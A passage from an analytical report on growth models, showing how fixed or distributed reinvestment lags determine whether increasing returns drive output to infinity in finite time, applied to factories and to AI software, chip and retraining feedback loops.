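None of these steps sets a known minimum build time for a whole factory. Fernandes and Rigato mention that Wuhan built hospitals in weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic by bringing in workers and machinery from across China and working day and night. A hospital has no production line to commission, so this is evidence only about how fast buildings can go up. If complete factories could be built in six weeks instead of six months at no extra cost, the doubling time would fall from 6 months to 4.6 months at a = 2, and from about 11 weeks to 6 weeks at a = 8.7.

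## Increasing returns: why a fixed lag prevents infinite output in finite time

So far, this report has assumed that output per unit of capital, A, stays the same as the economy grows. If A rises with the size of the economy, growth speeds up, and in some models output becomes infinite at a definite date. A minimum reinvestment lag of even one day keeps output finite at every date, but growth can still accelerate without limit.

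### How output becomes infinite

Suppose capital starts at K = 1 and grows according to dK/dt = K², with time in years. The growth rate then equals K, so it is 1 a year at first and doubles whenever capital doubles. The solution is

K = 1/(1 − t).

Capital reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first year, and capital becomes infinite at t = 1.

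The same happens with any exponent above one. If dK/dt = cK^(1+ε), where ε is positive, capital becomes infinite after 1/(εg₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. A smaller ε only postpones the date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation for AI systems that improve their own software. With the paper's purely illustrative values, ε = 0.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, software quality becomes infinite after 16.65 months.

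Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model that predicts infinite output in finite time can still describe a long stretch of growth well, as an exponential curve often does until something runs out. But the model must fail before the date at which its output becomes infinite, and a lag is one of the things it may have left out.

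### Where increasing returns come from

Erdil and Besiroglu's review gets increasing returns from research. Every factory can use a new method at once, so research raises the productivity of all capital, and a larger economy can pay for more research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output is Y = A·K^β and productivity grows according to

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ,

where I is research spending. The exponent λ measures how much extra spending speeds up research, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. Growth leads to an infinity if λ/φ + β is greater than one.

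Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ ≈ 0.32 for the American economy from earlier work by Bloom and colleagues. If doubling all capital would double output at a given level of technology, β is 1 and β + λ/φ is 1.32. Doubling capital then raises productivity by about 25% once research has caught up, so output rises about 2.5-fold, which corresponds roughly to ε = 0.32. The condition for increasing returns still holds if β is as low as 0.68, which is why they consider increasing returns hard to avoid once capital can do all the work.

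### The same economy with a one-year lag

Now suppose every investment takes exactly one year to become productive:

dK/dt = K(t−1)².

Devec's *Long-run economic growth model*, a page on an economics wiki, describes this kind of equation as a way to combine a lag with continuous change. We can solve the equation one year at a time. Suppose capital stood at 1 throughout the year before t = 0. Capital then grows at a rate of 1² = 1 during the first year, so K = 1 + t, which reaches 2 at the end of the year.

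In the second year, capital one year earlier was t, so new capital arrives at a rate of t². Integrating gives K = 2 + (t³ − 1)/3, which reaches 4.33 at the end of the second year. That formula determines the rate at which capital arrives in the third year, and so on.

Capital can't become infinite in any of these years. The investment that arrives during a year depends only on capital in the year before, which is finite. Adding up a finite flow over one year gives a finite total, so capital stays finite throughout the new year. The same argument applies to each later year, and it would still hold if investment rose exponentially with capital instead of with its square.

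For a rougher version that needs only arithmetic, suppose all the capital funded during a year arrives together at the end of it. Then

K(n+1) = K(n) + K(n)².

| Years | No lag | Capital arrives at the end of each year | Every investment takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Infinite | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | – | 6 | 4.3 |
| 3 | – | 42 | 13.3 |
| 4 | – | 1,806 | 78 |
| 5 | – | 3,263,442 | about 1,560 |

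The yearly version grows faster because its average wait is only six months. Once K is large, the next year's value is close to K², so the number of digits roughly doubles every year. If returns are K^(1+ε) instead, the logarithm of capital is multiplied by about 1 + ε each year.

When every investment takes a full year, the logarithm of capital approaches the same pattern more slowly. The logarithm is multiplied by 1.69 between the fourth and fifth years, and this factor rises slowly towards 2. The lag keeps capital finite, but it still passes 10^60 by the tenth year.

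Li and colleagues prove a similar result for AI software, where new systems contribute to research only after a fixed deployment delay. Any delay greater than zero prevents software quality from becoming infinite in finite time, and the logarithm of quality eventually grows by a constant factor during each delay. At their illustrative values the factor is 1.386, so the logarithm doubles about every two delays. The result also holds in a version of the model where improvements arrive at random times.

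### How quickly can growth accelerate?

The lag also limits how fast the growth rate itself can rise. New capital arrives today at a rate of cK(t−T)^(1+ε), so this flow is growing 1 + ε times as fast as the capital stock was growing one lag ago. While growth is accelerating, the stock grows more slowly than the flow of new capital into it. The growth rate, g, therefore satisfies

g(t) < (1 + ε)·g(t−T).

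With ε = 0.32, the growth rate can rise by at most 32% during each lag, so doubling it takes at least two and a half lags. An economy that doubles every year would therefore need at least seven and a half years to start doubling every six months if the lag were three years, and at least seven and a half months if the lag were three months.

Without a lag, acceleration has no such limit. At ε = 0.32, the growth rate would take 1.6 years to rise from 1 to 2 per year, but only about two months to rise from 10 to 20 per year.

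After many lags, the growth rate becomes roughly proportional to the logarithm of capital. Ord describes the same kind of growth with the equation dA/dt = A·log A, where A is the capability of an AI system. Its solution overtakes every exponential curve but never becomes infinite. Ord argues that models of AI progress usually miss this possibility because they assume that the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A. Under that assumption, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in finite time.

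A very short lag makes little practical difference. In the dK/dt = K² example with a lag of one day, capital follows the no-lag curve closely for most of the year, because a day is short compared with the doubling time. Capital is still finite when the year ends, but within about another month it passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land, energy or something else would have stopped the growth long before then, with or without the lag.

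### Lags that shrink

A faster economy might shorten its lags, and if they shrink quickly enough, output can again become infinite in finite time. Suppose each round of investment takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3. Infinitely many rounds then fit within 24 months. If round n instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the lag still falls towards zero, but the total time grows without limit, so capital is finite at every date. Ten rounds take 35 months, and a hundred take 62.

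Ord calls the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop its generation time, and concludes that infinite output in finite time is possible only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Larger improvements in each generation can't make up for a fixed generation time. The previous section's cost rule, in which owners keep the lag at a constant fraction of the doubling time, would shorten the generation time fast enough. But once lags reached some minimum, the year-by-year argument would apply again, with that minimum in place of the year.

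In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve roughly proportional to 1/(t* − t) to two thousand years of world population. The curve becomes infinite at t*, which they estimated as Friday, 13 November 2026. But newborns take well over a decade to become parents, and parents can have only so many children in that time. Because of this minimum lag, the population would have stayed finite even with unlimited food.

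### Why a spread lag keeps the infinity

The average lag can't tell us whether capital becomes infinite. Suppose the lag averages one year but is exponential, as in the earlier calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu. If I is now the flow of investment that becomes productive, then

dK/dt = I,
dI/dt = K² − I.

If K and I both start at 1, capital becomes infinite in a little under three years without a fixed lag. With a fixed one-year lag, it reaches only about 11 in that time.

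The difference arises because an exponential lag lets some spending become productive almost immediately. About 0.3% of each day's spending becomes productive within a day. That hardly matters while K is small, but spending grows with the square of K, so 0.3% of one day's spending eventually exceeds the entire capital stock. The same then happens with the even smaller share that becomes productive within an hour, and later with the share that does so within a second.

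Appleby and Patterson (2017), in *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations*, study equations in which the present rate of change depends on a weighted sum over the past. Here the weight, w(τ), gives the rate at which investment becomes productive after a wait of τ. They prove that if w is continuous and positive everywhere, including at a wait of zero, whether capital becomes infinite in finite time depends only on the returns. For returns of K^(1+ε), it always does. The values of w at longer waits can affect only when this happens.

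Capital becomes infinite later than it would without a lag, but it rises more steeply near the end. If output is proportional to K², capital near the final date t* grows in proportion to 1/(t* − t)², compared with 1/(t* − t) without a lag.

Ichida (2026), in *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, reaches the same conclusion for a slightly different equation, which averages past values with exponentially fading weights and then raises the average to a power p. For any p above one, the solution becomes infinite however slowly the weights fade.

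A spread lag does keep capital finite in some borderline cases. If investment is K·(ln K)², it grows more slowly than any power of K above one, but without a lag capital still becomes infinite in finite time. By Appleby and Patterson's criterion, a spread lag prevents this.

Dividing the project into stages doesn't prevent infinite output in finite time when returns are K^(1+ε). With two or more exponential stages in sequence, no investment can arrive after a wait of exactly zero, but some can arrive after any longer wait, however short. Output therefore still becomes infinite in finite time, by a theorem of Brunner and Yang that Appleby and Patterson quote. This would be true even with 100 stages, although fewer than one project in 10^60 would then finish within a tenth of the average time. No builder could rely on projects that rare, so the infinite output results from the choice of probability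 distribution and is not evidence about real construction.

If every investment takes at least a week to produce capital, output cannot become infinite in finite time, whatever the average lag. All the capital arriving in the coming week comes from spending that has already happened, so we can repeat the earlier argument one week at a time.

### When only part of the loop has a lag

Capital and research may have different lags. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with β = 1, suppose new capital takes a year to start producing but research raises productivity immediately. Past output has already determined the capital that will be working over the next year. If a fixed share of output goes to research, productivity during that year follows

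dA/dt ∝ K^λ·A^(1+λ−φ).

Productivity can become infinite within the year only if λ is greater than φ. Here λ/φ = 0.32, so the construction lag prevents this even though research has no lag. If the ratio were above one, research could make productivity infinite without any new factories, and only a lag in research would prevent it.

Estimates for AI software are often above one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Slow factory construction might therefore do little to limit software acceleration, at least until software approaches its own limits.

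A lag can even make solutions infinite in equations that also depend on the present state. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, reviews this research and credits the first example to Eremin and colleagues, who showed that adding a constant delay to an oscillating system could make its solutions infinite. The year-by-year argument still holds, because it covers only equations where the accelerating feedback passes through the lag.

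In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which production generates data as a by-product. The data make capital more productive and let it take over more tasks from people. They prove that when households can also accumulate capital, there is a path on which output becomes infinite by a finite date and every task has been automated by then. This holds even if additional data bring steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly.

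To explain the result, Farboodi and colleagues consider an AK economy with a fixed saving rate s, whose output Y grows at a rate of at least sA − δ. If data make A proportional to Y^ω, with ω above zero, this growth rate rises with output, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

The proof assumes that both data and capital enter production as soon as they exist. It fails if either has a minimum delay. Suppose new machines take at least a month to install. The number of machines working over the next month is then already fixed, and with fixed capital, data can produce only finite growth. If instead data take a month to improve the AI systems, productivity is fixed for that month and capital grows at most exponentially. In both cases output is still finite at the end of the month, and the same argument applies to each following month.

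### Lags in AI feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three ways AI could speed up its own progress, each with its own lag. AI could write better software, design better chips, or run the factories that make chips. In 2025, Forethought put the main software lag at about three months, the time it takes to train a leading AI system. Changes made after training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. New chip technology takes many months because manufacturers must introduce it into their plants and then make a stock of new chips. Expanding chip production takes years because it requires new plants.

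| Feedback loop | Main lag | Forethought's chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | About 3 months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% |

These chances are for each loop alone, after full automation, and exclude human obstacles such as regulation. Forethought puts the chance at about 90% with all three loops running. The loop with the longest lag is the most likely to accelerate, but a fixed lag would also make its acceleration the most gradual. However, Forethought expects the lags to shrink, because AI systems that had improved quickly through software could find faster ways to build chip plants.

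In one of its scenarios, software alone isn't enough for accelerating progress. All three loops together start slowly because of their lags, but eventually reach doubling times of months or less. In another, a large software explosion comes first and shortens the hardware lags before they have much effect. The two scenarios may end at similar speeds, but the first is slower at the start because building plants takes years.

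### Does retraining stop a software explosion?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from a rough estimate that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. But if training still takes three months, faster research alone can't double the overall pace. Developers also have to halve the training time.

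They can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable system with half the computation, in half the time. The overall pace then doubles after six software doublings rather than five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate much faster. For example, if one software doubling would have doubled the pace, it now takes two.

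Retraining doesn't remove the infinity in this model because the lag keeps halving. After ten halvings, a three-month training run would take about two hours. This requires developers to spread training across more and more chips at once. Forethought notes that if they can't, retraining could slow the explosion much more.

A minimum training time would change the result, but only after a lot of progress. Suppose training can't take less than a week. Cutting it from three months to a week takes 3.7 halvings, or about 22 doublings of software efficiency, which is about a five-million-fold improvement. Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency can improve about a trillion-fold in total, so on these assumptions the minimum would start to matter a little over halfway to that limit, measured in doublings.

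The same note calculates how long software would take to become infinite if AI suddenly automated all research at a time when training took 100 days. In the central case, retraining raises the time from about 5 months to 16. If training initially takes 30 days instead, the time is 10 months.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | Months to infinity without retraining | Months with retraining, starting at 100 days |
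|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

These delays are much longer than 20% because developers haven't had time to shorten training before the explosion begins. But the calculation can't test whether retraining prevents an infinity, because it assumes continuous training, in which half of all computation constantly improves the current system and better algorithms help immediately. As with the exponential lag, there is no minimum delay, so the calculation still reaches infinity in finite time. It would not if each new system had to finish training before it could contribute.

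Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. In the equations with increasing returns and a fixed lag, however, the growth rate keeps rising after the lag stops shrinking, because each generation improves on the last by a larger factor than the previous one did. If every training run instead made AI systems, say, ten times as capable, progress would become exponential once the training time stopped falling. So even without infinite output, the growth rate would keep rising after that point only if much more research during each run led to a much larger improvement in the next system.
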